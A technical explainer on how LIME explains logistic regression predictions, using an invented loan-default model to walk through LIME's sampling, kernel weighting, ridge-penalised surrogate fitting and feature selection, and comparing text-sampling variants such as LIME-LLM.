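# LIME explanations of logistic regression: sampling, cost and stability

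## Logistic regression and the question LIME answers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It alters the input many times, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. The weights of the small model are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, including those whose workings people cannot follow, such as neural networks and random forests of a thousand trees. It has since become one of the most common tools of its kind. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original by January 2025.

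Logistic regression is a much simpler model, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes that is common in medicine, credit scoring and the social sciences. A short list of numbers determines all its predictions, and anyone who has those numbers can calculate exactly how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. This makes logistic regression a good model for studying LIME, because LIME's explanations can be compared with the correct answer.

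### From a weighted sum to a probability

Suppose a lender wants the probability p that a borrower will default. Logistic regression sets the logarithm of the odds of default equal to a weighted sum of the borrower's features, such as debt and income. It doesn't set p itself equal to the weighted sum because the sum can be any number, while p must stay between 0 and 1.

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p). In the worked figures of UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives log-odds of about −4.6. Log-odds run over the whole number line, so a weighted sum can stand for them without any trouble at the edges:

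log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a feature, each β is the coefficient that multiplies it, and β₀ is the intercept, the log-odds when every feature is zero. Writing z for the whole right-hand side and solving for p gives the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The coefficient βⱼ is therefore the change in log-odds when xⱼ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed, whatever the starting log-odds. The same increase multiplies the odds by exp(βⱼ), which statisticians call the odds ratio. One of UCLA's examples predicts whether a student is in an honours class, and the coefficient on the maths score is 0.156, so each extra point in maths raises the odds by about 17% for weak and strong students alike.

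How much a coefficient changes a probability depends on the starting probability. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who both learn that a feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so that one more unit multiplies the odds by five. That unit raises Alice's risk from 0.10 to about 0.36 and Bob's from 0.25 to about 0.63. Only Bob crosses the 0.5 line that separates low risk from high.

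The slope of the sigmoid accounts for the difference. Differentiating p with respect to z gives exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z))², which equals p(1 − p). Since z itself changes by βⱼ for each unit of xⱼ, the chain rule gives the slope of the probability with respect to feature j:

∂p/∂xⱼ = p(1 − p) βⱼ

Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, call this quantity the marginal effect. The factor p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same coefficient changes the probability about 25 times as fast at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Because p depends on all the features, the effect of any one feature depends on the values of the others, even though the model has no interaction terms. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019), in *Marginal Effects*, point out that a logistic regression therefore has no single marginal effect for a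 whole population. Analysts usually report an average, which is too large for some people and too small for others.

### A default model with three features

A small invented model makes all this concrete. It predicts loan default from three independent features: debt, income and number of open accounts. All three are standardised, which means that 0 is the average over the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The intercept is −1. The applicant in question has high debt (1.5), somewhat low income (−0.5) and slightly more open accounts than average (0.2). The log-odds are

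−1 + 1.2 × 1.5 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.22

and the sigmoid turns 1.22 into a default probability of about 0.77. At that point p(1 − p) is about 0.176, and multiplying it by each coefficient gives the slopes.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Applicant's value | Slope of the probability | Exact attribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
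| Income | −0.8 | 0.45 | −0.5 | −0.14 | 0.4 |
| Open accounts | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The slopes hold only for this applicant. Someone with debt of −1, income of 1 and an average number of accounts has log-odds of −3 and a default probability of about 0.05. That person's slope for debt is about 0.05, a quarter of the applicant's. The slopes also hold only for small changes. If the applicant's debt rose by a full unit, to 2.5, the probability would rise from 0.77 to 0.92. This is an increase of 0.15 rather than the 0.21 calculated from the slope alone, because the curve flattens as the probability nears 1.

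The last column of the table instead shows how much each feature moves this applicant's log-odds away from the average borrower's. The exact attribution of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the feature's mean. The means here are all zero, so each attribution is the coefficient times the value, which gives 1.8, 0.4 and 0.02. These add up to 2.22, the difference between the applicant's log-odds of 1.22 and the −1 of a borrower who is average on every feature.

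Income shows how far apart the two columns can be. Its slope is negative, because more income would lower the risk. Its attribution is positive, because this applicant has less income than average and the shortfall pushed the risk up. Both figures are correct. (For open accounts the two happen to round to the same number, but the units differ and the match means nothing.)

The attributions are in log-odds because a feature's contribution to the probability depends on the order in which the features change. If we change the features one at a time from the average borrower's values to the applicant's, income adds 0.085 to the probability when it changes first and 0.078 when it changes last. It adds 0.4 to the log-odds in any order.

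Using the mean as the starting point is a convention, and not everyone follows it. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value without subtracting the mean. In its small example, two 0/1 features each have a coefficient of 0.422, and an input of (1, 0) gets attributions of 0.422 and 0. If each feature equals 1 half the time, measuring from the mean would instead give 0.211 and −0.211, so the absence of the second feature would count as evidence. The two conventions agree for standardised features, such as those of the default model, because their mean is 0.

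The figure of 1.8 describes the model exactly, but it doesn't show that debt causes defaults to that degree. Norton and Dowd show that the coefficients of a logistic regression generally change when an analyst adds another relevant variable, even one unrelated to those already present, so the figure applies only to this model with these three features. LIME has the same limit because it also explains a model's output, not the causes of defaults.

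### What LIME does

LIME needs only the model's outputs for the inputs it sends, and some information about the data to generate those inputs. It does not use the coefficients. For the loan applicant, it follows five steps.

1. Perturb: LIME generates a large number of artificial inputs, or perturbed samples, by rules that differ between tables, text and images.
2. Query: it passes each perturbed sample to the model and records the default probability that comes back.
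3. Weight: it gives each sample a weight that shrinks with distance from the applicant.
4. Fit: it fits a small linear model, the surrogate, to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on heavily weighted samples count most.
5. Report: it lists the surrogate's largest coefficients with their signs.

The output of the last step differs from a regression table because LIME, by default, cuts numerical features into ranges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes an explanation in which it is important that a feature lies between 1.5 and 7.8, and the coefficient belongs to that condition. For the applicant, one line of the output would be about debt being in the top range, and its coefficient would apply to being in that range rather than outside it.

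Ribeiro and colleagues state the procedure as an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The instance x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, here the applicant. The model is f, and for a classifier f(x) is usually the probability of the class in question. G is a family of models simple enough to read, and g is one of them. πₓ assigns the weights by closeness to x. The loss L measures how badly g reproduces f in the neighbourhood that πₓ defines, so a low loss means high local fidelity. Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω(g).

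For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each perturbed sample has two versions. The version z uses the model's own features and is the input to f. The version z′ is a string of zeros and ones and is the input to the surrogate. In text, for instance, z′ records which words of the original sentence are still present, whatever numerical encoding the model uses. The penalty in the original paper is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for one with more. The default model has three features, so the penalty has no effect there when K is three or more. For a text classifier with thousands of words, the penalty is the main reason the explanation stays short.

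LIME answers, roughly, the question of which short weighted sum of 0/1 variables best reproduces the model's probabilities around the instance. Its coefficients are in probability units and depend on where the samples fall and how fast their weights shrink with distance, neither of which is part of the logistic regression. In contrast, a slope describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and an exact attribution measures a distance from the mean in log-odds.

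### Why explain a model that is already readable

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, LIME's main rival, states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". This is hard to dispute for a logistic regression with three features. A lender who has the table above learns nothing more about this applicant from LIME. People still run LIME on logistic regressions, and some of their reasons are better than others.

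One reason to use LIME on a logistic regression is to explain different models in the same way. An organisation may have a logistic regression in one product and a neural network in the next, and may replace either at any time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that a single explanation method lets users keep the same display when the model changes, and lets designers compare candidate models on equal terms. They use the same kind of bar chart to explain how a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings each classify the sentiment of "This is not bad." This is convenient, but for the logistic regression it replaces an exact explanation with an approximate one, and they concede that some domains may require exact explanations on legal or ethical grounds. Lending could well be one of these domains.

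Another reason for using LIME is the wish for effects in probabilities. Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, and analysed 36 responses. Participants saw a two-feature model's coefficients, an input and its output, and had to pick the approximate change in output when one feature moved. For logistic regressions, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were right. The same people mostly answered correctly for a linearised version with coefficients in probability units; the gap in success rates was somewhere between 23 and 50 percentage points. Participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at, so the result probably overstates the difficulty for someone who recognises a logistic regression and has a calculator. The survey is still good evidence that raw coefficients are hard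 to interpret. It is much weaker evidence for using LIME, because p(1 − p)βⱼ gives a local effect in probabilities with one multiplication and no sampling.

The case for using LIME is much stronger when people can't interpret the model's features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies, using the outputs of an early layer of a neural network as features. The model was a weighted sum in log-odds, so exact attributions were easy to compute, but they and the coefficients were useless to a human reader because nobody knows what the features stand for. The researchers had deliberately chosen 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME explained the model's predictions by highlighting patches of the image, and it highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier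 before seeing explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers planted the flaw and had no comparison group that took a second look at the photographs without explanations.

The last reason is to test LIME itself. The right attributions for a logistic regression can be calculated, whereas nobody can say what the right explanation of a large neural network is. The original paper already included a check of this sort on sparse logistic regressions. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) ran such checks systematically on 40 tabular datasets, reasoning that a method that cannot explain a simple model should not be trusted on a complicated one. LIME passed for linear regression but frequently failed for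 logistic regression. Even a pass on simple models would not show that LIME can explain complicated ones.

Such a test has to compare quantities on the same scale. LIME usually fits probabilities, so its coefficient for the loan applicant's debt should not be expected to equal 1.8. Rahnama and colleagues dealt with this by having LIME explain the log-odds instead.

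## How LIME draws perturbed samples around an instance

For a text, LIME creates perturbed samples by removing some of the words from copies of the original. For a table, the standard Python package by default generates new rows from summary statistics of the training data, and the values in the row being explained have almost no effect on them.

### The default sampler for tables

The LIME package takes the training data as input, although it doesn't train the model. According to LIME's own tutorial on nbviewer, the package uses this data to calculate the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numerical feature, and the frequency of each value of each categorical feature.

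*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the LIME package's source code for tables, both describe LIME's sampling procedure. The steps below apply it to the loan applicant, assuming that debt, income and open accounts each follow a bell curve in the training data and range from −3 to 3.

1. Cut each feature into bins. The boundaries are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, here −0.67, 0 and 0.67 for all three features. LIME also stores the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. In the top bin these are 1.27 and 0.49.
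2. Find the applicant's bins. Debt of 1.5 is in the top bin, income of −0.5 in the second and open accounts of 0.2 in the third.
3. Draw a bin for each feature at random. The probability of a bin is its share of the training data, which for quartiles is a quarter.
4. Draw a value inside that bin. The value comes from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with the bin's own mean and standard deviation that stops at the bin's edges. The outer bins end at the lowest and highest training values.
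5. Compare the bins. The binary feature is 1 if the drawn bin is the applicant's bin and 0 if it is any other.

The values from step 4 go to the model, and the zeros and ones from step 5 go to the surrogate.

Say the draws for one sample pick the top bin for debt, the bottom bin for income and the third bin for open accounts, and then the values 0.9, −1.1 and 0.4 inside them. The model's log-odds are

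−1 + 1.2 × 0.9 + (−0.8) × (−1.1) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.00

which is a default probability of 0.73. Debt and open accounts landed in the applicant's bins and income did not, so the binary features are 1, 0 and 1. For another sample, say the draws pick the second bin for debt, the second for income and the top one for open accounts, with values of −0.3, −0.2 and 1.4. Then the log-odds are

−1 + 1.2 × (−0.3) + (−0.8) × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.4 = −1.06

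and the probability is 0.26. Only income matches this time.

| Row | Debt | Income | Open accounts | Binary features | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.77 |
| Sample A | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.73 |
| Sample B | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.26 |

The first row is always the unaltered applicant, so a run with the default 5,000 rows contains 4,999 random ones. The surrogate is fitted only to predict the last column of this table from the column before it.

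A binary feature of 1 means that the sampled value falls in the same bin as the instance's value, not that the two are equal. Knab and colleagues describe a 1 as a feature that LIME retains, which is right for words but not for binned numbers. Sample A has a 1 for debt although its debt is 0.9 and the applicant's is 1.5. With income and open accounts held at the applicant's values, the default probability rises from 0.56 at the bottom of the top debt bin to 0.95 at its upper end, but the surrogate's input is the same for all those rows. Conversely, raising debt only from 0.66 to 0.68 crosses a bin boundary and changes the feature from 0 to 1.

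The draws also reproduce the training data only roughly. If debt follows a bell curve, borrowers in the top bin cluster near its lower edge at 0.67, but LIME's draws are densest around the bin's mean of 1.27. The bins are not always equally likely either. If 60% of borrowers have no missed payments, the 25th and 50th percentiles of that feature are both 0. The binning code in uithub's copy of the package merges these two boundaries, so the bin for no missed payments appears in 60% of the samples.

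### Other settings and other kinds of data

The official LIME documentation gives these defaults for tables:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| num_samples | 5,000 | Sets the number of rows, including the instance |
| discretize_continuous | True | Cuts numerical features into bins |
| discretizer | quartile | Makes four bins; the alternatives are deciles and an entropy rule |
| sample_around_instance | False | Centres normal draws on the training mean rather than the instance |
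| sampling_method | gaussian | Draws at random; the alternative is Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly |

Deciles make the bins narrower. The top bin for debt starts at 1.28 instead of 0.67, so a match gives more information about the value, but only one row in a thousand would match the applicant on all three features. The entropy rule fits a small decision tree to the training labels and uses its splits as bin boundaries, which gives at most eight bins.

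With binning off, LIME draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution with the standard deviation of the training data, and fits the surrogate to the values themselves. The distribution is centred on the training mean unless the user sets sample_around_instance to True, which centres it on the instance. This matters for someone as far from average as the applicant. About 1.7% of samples drawn around the mean have all three features within half a standard deviation of the applicant's values, compared with about 5.6% of samples drawn around the applicant. Even then, most samples are not very close, because the spread is still that of the whole training set.

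The sample_around_instance setting is easy to misuse because, in the source code that Hugging Face hosts, it has an effect only when binning is off. Binning is on by default, so a user who changes only this setting gets the same sampler as before, with no warning. The code's description of the tabular explainer adds to the confusion by saying that LIME perturbs numerical features with normal draws, which the default never does in that form. *Local Surrogate (LIME)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, also describes LIME as drawing each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation.

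LIME samples categorical features the same way as binned numeric ones, but without drawing a value within the bin. The code turns each binned number into a category and then handles both kinds together. If 50% of borrowers rent, 40% have a mortgage and 10% own their home outright, LIME draws housing status in those proportions. The binary feature is 1 when the drawn status matches the applicant's, so it is 1 in half the samples for a renter and in a tenth of them for an outright owner.

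Gruber warns in *LIME and Sampling*, a chapter on the R and Python packages, that a rare category may never be sampled, which leaves the surrogate with no information about it. A category that one borrower in 5,000 has will be missing from all 4,999 random rows about 37% of the time. If the applicant belongs to that category, only the applicant's own row then has a 1, and the category's coefficient depends on a single prediction.

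LIME perturbs a text by removing words. In uithub's copy of the code, it first picks how many distinct words to remove, from one to all of them with equal probability, and then picks which words to remove. By default, it deletes every occurrence of each chosen word. "This is not bad." has four distinct words, so about a quarter of its random samples lose all four and contain only spaces and a full stop. There are only 15 ways to remove at least one word from this sentence, so the 4,999 random samples are repeats of those 15.

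Deleting words suits a logistic regression on word counts very well, because it sets a word's count to zero and changes the log-odds by exactly the word's coefficient times its count. Ungrammatical samples such as "This not" are not a problem, since the model ignores word order. If the features are rescaled by the length of the text, as they often are, deleting one word also slightly changes the features for the other words, so the change in log-odds no longer exactly equals that product.

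### Where the code departs from the 2016 paper

Ribeiro and colleagues define sampling in terms of the 0/1 version of the instance. LIME keeps a random subset of the ones, of random size, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into an input for the model, so each sample is a piece of the instance. The text code does almost exactly this. The image code is similar, but it keeps each patch with probability 1/2, so most samples of a finely divided image keep about half of it. The default is 1,000 samples for images and 5,000 for text.

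The code for tabular data works in the opposite order. It first generates a complete row without reference to the instance, then compares the two to get the zeros and ones. The 2016 paper does not describe quartile bins or truncated normal draws. Gruber notes that the R and Python packages both estimate a distribution for each feature and draw from it, instead of perturbing the original data. By default, the R package draws uniformly within a bin, unlike the Python package.

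LIME results on tabular data depend on which program produced them, so findings from one version may not apply to another. The package maintainers' list of open tasks, in uithub's copy, includes finding better ways to sample around a data point in a table and better alternatives to binning.

### How local the samples are

With its default settings, LIME draws samples across the whole range of the training data. Each feature has a one in four chance of landing in the applicant's bin. Among the 4,999 random rows, about 78 therefore match the applicant on all three features and about 700 match on two. The other 4,200 or so match on one or none. The model's average predicted probability of default over these rows is about a third, compared with 0.77 for the applicant.

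A sampled row is much less likely to share all of the instance's bins when there are more features. With ten binned features, the chance is about one in a million, so a run of 5,000 samples will almost certainly contain no match other than the instance itself.

With the same random seed, LIME's default sampler draws the same rows whichever instance it is explaining. The model would receive the same 4,999 random rows for the applicant as for the low-risk borrower from the previous section. Only the zeros and ones, and the weights LIME calculates from them, would differ. The samples are "around the instance" only because the next step gives more weight to rows that resemble it.

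*Local Surrogate (LIME)* calls it problematic that the samples come from the centre of the training data, but mentions the benefit that some samples are more likely to get a different prediction from the instance's. This matters most for flexible models. A decision tree can give the same output to every input close to the applicant, so a sampler that stayed close would find no effect of any feature. Logistic regression has no such flat steps, so it always has a local slope.

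Wide sampling is a problem for logistic regression as well. The applicant's predicted probability changes about four times as steeply with debt as the low-risk borrower's. The dataset contains samples resembling both, so a straight line fitted to them has a slope that mixes the two. Fitting the line to log-odds would avoid this, because the model's log-odds have the same slope for every borrower.

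### Combinations that never occur

LIME draws each feature separately, so the samples lose any correlation between features. Gruber calls this a total loss of the covariance structure and warns that it can create points that the real data could not produce. The default model as it stands does not have this problem because its three features are independent, but the problem would arise with real credit data, where features are correlated.

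A lender's model might use loan size and monthly payment, which have a correlation of 0.9. If both are normally distributed, fewer than one borrower in 10,000 has a loan in the top quarter and a payment in the bottom quarter. In LIME's samples, one in 16 has this combination, or about 312 in a run. The same rates apply to the reverse combination, a small loan with a large payment.

A logistic regression applies the same weighted sum to these imaginary borrowers as to any others, so its log-odds extrapolate linearly, but its predictions can still be extreme. Correlated features often get large coefficients of opposite signs. For example, suppose loan size has a coefficient of 2, monthly payment has −1.5 and the intercept is −1. The table shows the predictions for borrowers at the average of their bins.

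| Loan size | Monthly payment | Default probability | Found in real data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | Top quarter | 0.41 | Often |
| Bottom quarter | Bottom quarter | 0.16 | Often |
| Top quarter | Bottom quarter | 0.97 | Almost never |
| Bottom quarter | Top quarter | 0.004 | Almost never |

The two effects mostly cancel among real borrowers but frequently add up in LIME's samples, and the explanation will show two strong, opposing effects. This accurately reflects the formula, whose coefficients are large and opposed, but it poorly describes what separates one actual borrower from another.

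Drawing loan size and payment independently lets the surrogate separate their effects on the model's output. This would be impossible if the two always moved together in the samples, as they do in the data. For a logistic regression, it is reasonable to accept samples from empty regions in exchange, because the same coefficients determine the model's output there and elsewhere.

Sampling where there is no training data is a bigger problem with a flexible model, such as a neural network or a random forest. Such a model has no single formula that ties these empty regions to the rest, and no training example corrected its output there. Its prediction for a huge loan with a tiny payment could be almost anything, yet LIME fits the surrogate to those predictions along with the sensible ones. Gruber did not run into this problem while preparing the chapter and suggests, without having measured it,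 that most commonly used models behave well where data are sparse.

A version of this problem arises in logistic regression when columns depend mathematically on each other. Analysts often add the square of a feature as an extra column, and LIME may then pair a debt of 2 with a squared debt of 0.1. They also tend to split a category into several 0/1 columns. If renting, having a mortgage and owning outright are separate columns with the frequencies given earlier, 52% of LIME's samples have no housing status or more than one. The remedy is to give LIME the original columns and calculate the derived ones inside the prediction function. Every sample then has exactly one housing status and a squared debt that matches its debt.

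### Other ways to generate the samples

Several alternatives change only the distribution LIME samples from. ELI5, another Python library, uses kernel density estimation, which smooths the training data into a continuous distribution. If all features are estimated jointly, each sample is a real row plus a little noise, so most combinations of feature values stay plausible. The R package also offers kernel density estimation, but for one feature at a time, which again loses the correlations between features. Other variants, such as DLIME and GLIME, change the sampling mainly to make repeated runs agree.

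Recent work on text uses language models to write the samples. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into fragments like "movie bad", which are unlike the normal sentences a classifier is trained on. Their method still begins with a string of zeros and ones. It keeps the words marked 1 and asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to replace the others with different words so that the sentence reads naturally. An earlier method, LLiMe, has a language model paraphrase the whole sentence, which changes many things at once and makes it hard to tell which change affected the prediction.

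LIME-LLM needs only 20 samples per explanation, all from a single request to the language model. The new words should preserve the classifier's original label in ten samples and push the classifier towards a different label in the other ten. For the second ten, the prompt forbids synonyms for important words so that the language model does not just replace "terrible" with "poor".

Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT, a neural network for text, with 50 sentences from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the probability that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would get 0.5.

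| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, ahead even of Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the network's internals. On a second measure, which depends more on the top-ranked words, Integrated Gradients scored higher than LIME-LLM on film reviews (0.483 against 0.425) and very slightly higher on hateful posts.

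The improvement over ordinary LIME, between 34% and 135%, is probably overstated. On two of the datasets, LIME scores far below a random ranking, and broken sentences alone would not obviously cause that. The paper gives LIME's default kernel width, which sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance, as 0.75. In uithub's copy, the text code defaults to 25 and multiplies distances by 100. If the experiments used 0.75, nearly every altered sentence had almost no weight, which could explain much of the gap.

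The score also measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that its language model predicts will matter, such as strong sentiment words, and these are close to the words a person would pick. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the language model and be weak evidence of what BERT used. Twenty samples are also very few for a linear fit, because a sentence with more than 20 words has more weights to estimate than samples. All the test texts were short, so the method's performance on longer documents is unknown.

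Replacing words with fluent alternatives instead of deleting them would make LIME worse for a logistic regression on word counts. If "terrible" has a coefficient of −2 and "great" has one of 1.8, deleting "terrible" raises the log-odds by 2, the size of its true contribution. Replacing it with "great" raises them by 3.8, but the surrogate's input records only that "terrible" is missing, so the surrogate attributes the entire increase to "terrible".

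## How the samples are weighted and a linear model is fitted to them

LIME's samples for tabular data are widely spread, so an explanation is local only if the samples that resemble the instance get much larger weights than the rest.

### The weight of each sample

In the source code that Hugging Face hosts, the weight of a perturbed sample z is

π(z) = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

where D is the distance between the sample and the instance, and ν is the kernel width. With binning on, LIME measures this distance between two strings of zeros and ones, and the instance's own string is all ones. A feature in a different bin adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the squared distance and a matching feature adds nothing. D² is therefore the number of features whose bin differs.

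For three features, the default width ν is about 1.30, so 2ν² is 3.375. Each mismatch multiplies the weight by exp(−1/3.375), or about 0.74. The table shows the effect on the 5,000 rows for the loan applicant.

| Features in a different bin | Weight | Expected rows | Share of rows | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 79 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 703 | 14% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2,109 | 42% | 44% |
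| 3 | 0.41 | 2,109 | 42% | 33% |

The weighting has little effect. Rows that share at most one bin with the applicant make up 84% of the sample and still receive 77% of the weight.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that counting bins is also a crude way to measure distance. Changing the applicant's open accounts from 0.2 to −0.01 lowers the weight to 0.74, while changing debt from 1.5 to 2.9 leaves it at 1. With binning off, LIME uses the distance between standardised values, which separates near samples from far ones much better. Sample A from the previous section would then have a weight of 0.80 instead of 0.74, and sample B would have 0.24 instead of 0.55.

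The formula in the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues has no factor of 2 in the denominator. Anyone who takes a width from the paper's formula has to divide it by √2 to get the same weights from the package.

Weights fall much faster for text. The text code multiplies cosine distance by 100 and uses a width of 25. For "This is not bad.", a sample has a weight of 0.87 with one word missing, 0.50 with two, 0.14 with three and 0.0003 with all four. The quarter of samples that lose every word therefore have almost no influence on the fit.

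### The default kernel width

In LIME's code, the default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives it as √(0.75d). The formula in LIME's documentation is "sqrt (number of columns) * 0.75", which is easy to misread.

The code's width is 1.30 for three features and 2.37 for ten. The other formula gives 1.50 and 2.74, about 15% more. With a width of 1.50, the weights for one, two and three mismatches would be 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. The paper's theorems hold for any width, so the discrepancy matters only to someone who puts the default width into the paper's formulas.

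Under either formula, the width grows with the square root of the number of features, d, so adding features doesn't reduce the weight of the most distant samples. A sample that differs from the instance on every feature has a squared distance of d, and 2ν² in the code is 1.125d, so its weight is exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41 whatever the number of features. With ten features, about 87% of the random rows have weights between 0.45 and 0.59, so LIME gives most of them similar weights.

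A user can set a narrower kernel. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that smaller widths recovered the local pattern more clearly in a simulation where the correct pattern was known. It also notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data, where the pattern is not known in advance. Changing the width can even reverse the sign of a coefficient.

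### The weighted fit and the ridge penalty

Write yᵢ for the model's probability on sample i, zᵢⱼ for its binary features and πᵢ for its weight. LIME picks the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ(β₁² + … + β_d²)

These β's belong to the surrogate and are not the coefficients of the logistic regression. The first part is the weighted squared error. The second is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, and λ sets its strength. The minimum has an exact formula:

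β̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λJ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z has one row per sample, containing a 1 for the intercept followed by the binary features. W is a diagonal matrix of the weights, and y is the column of probabilities. J is the identity matrix with its first entry set to 0, so that the penalty does not apply to the intercept. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary weighted least squares. LIME uses λ = 1, the default in scikit-learn, the Python library that does the fitting.

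A penalty of 1 is tiny next to the squared error from 5,000 samples. To see how tiny, note that LIME draws each feature's bin independently and that the weight is a product of one factor per feature. The binary features are therefore almost uncorrelated in the weighted data, and the penalty simply multiplies each coefficient by S/(S + λ), where S is the weighted sum of squares of that feature around its mean:

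S = Σ πᵢ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

For the applicant, S is about 563 for every feature, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients by 0.2%. The shrinkage becomes large only when the kernel is very narrow.

| Kernel width | Weight after one mismatch | S | Share of each coefficient that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 (default) | 0.74 | 563 | 99.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 45 | 98% |
| 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 7% |

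At a kernel width of 0.25, the rows that match the applicant on every feature hold practically all the weight. These rows have identical binary features, so they don't show how the prediction changes when a feature leaves its bin, and the penalty determines the coefficients. A user who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation may get coefficients near zero and wrongly conclude that no feature matters.

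Using few samples has a similar but milder effect. With 100 samples at the default width, S is about 11 and the coefficients shrink by 8%. A much larger penalty also shrinks the coefficients. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* describes 100 runs on a linear model with 5,000 samples and a width of 10. A penalty of 1 gave essentially the same coefficients as no penalty, but a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them.

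*OptiLIME* (2020) argues for dropping the ridge penalty. Ridge regression helps when noise in the data leaves many sets of coefficients almost equally plausible, but LIME's data are a model's outputs, which contain no noise. In the paper's example, a penalty of 1 badly distorts the fit at small kernel widths.

The argument is right about narrow kernels but less convincing for binned features, where two samples with the same zeros and ones can have quite different probabilities. This variation acts as noise in the surrogate's fit. The penalty also guarantees a unique solution when a binary feature never varies, for instance because every training row falls in one bin. Still, with the default kernel width and sample size, the penalty makes almost no difference.

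*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves a similar result for unbinned features. If the model is linear and LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance, the surrogate's coefficients converge to the model's as the number of samples grows, despite the weights and the penalty. The penalty loses its influence because the total squared error grows with each extra sample while the penalty does not. The result applies to logistic regression only if LIME explains the log-odds, which are linear in the features.

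### Which features the explanation shows

To keep the explanation short, LIME usually selects some of the features before the final fit. Ribeiro and colleagues call their procedure K-Lasso. Lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso weakens the penalty until the model has K features, then refits those features by least squares because the penalty has shrunk their Lasso coefficients.

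The LIME package uses Lasso only on request, although *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) describes it as the usual method. The default setting, "auto", chooses between two other methods according to how many features the user asks for.

| Features requested | Method | How it selects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | Forward selection | Adds one feature at a time, each time the one that most improves the weighted fit |
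| 7 or more | Highest weights | Fits all features with a penalty of 0.01 and keeps those with the largest coefficients |

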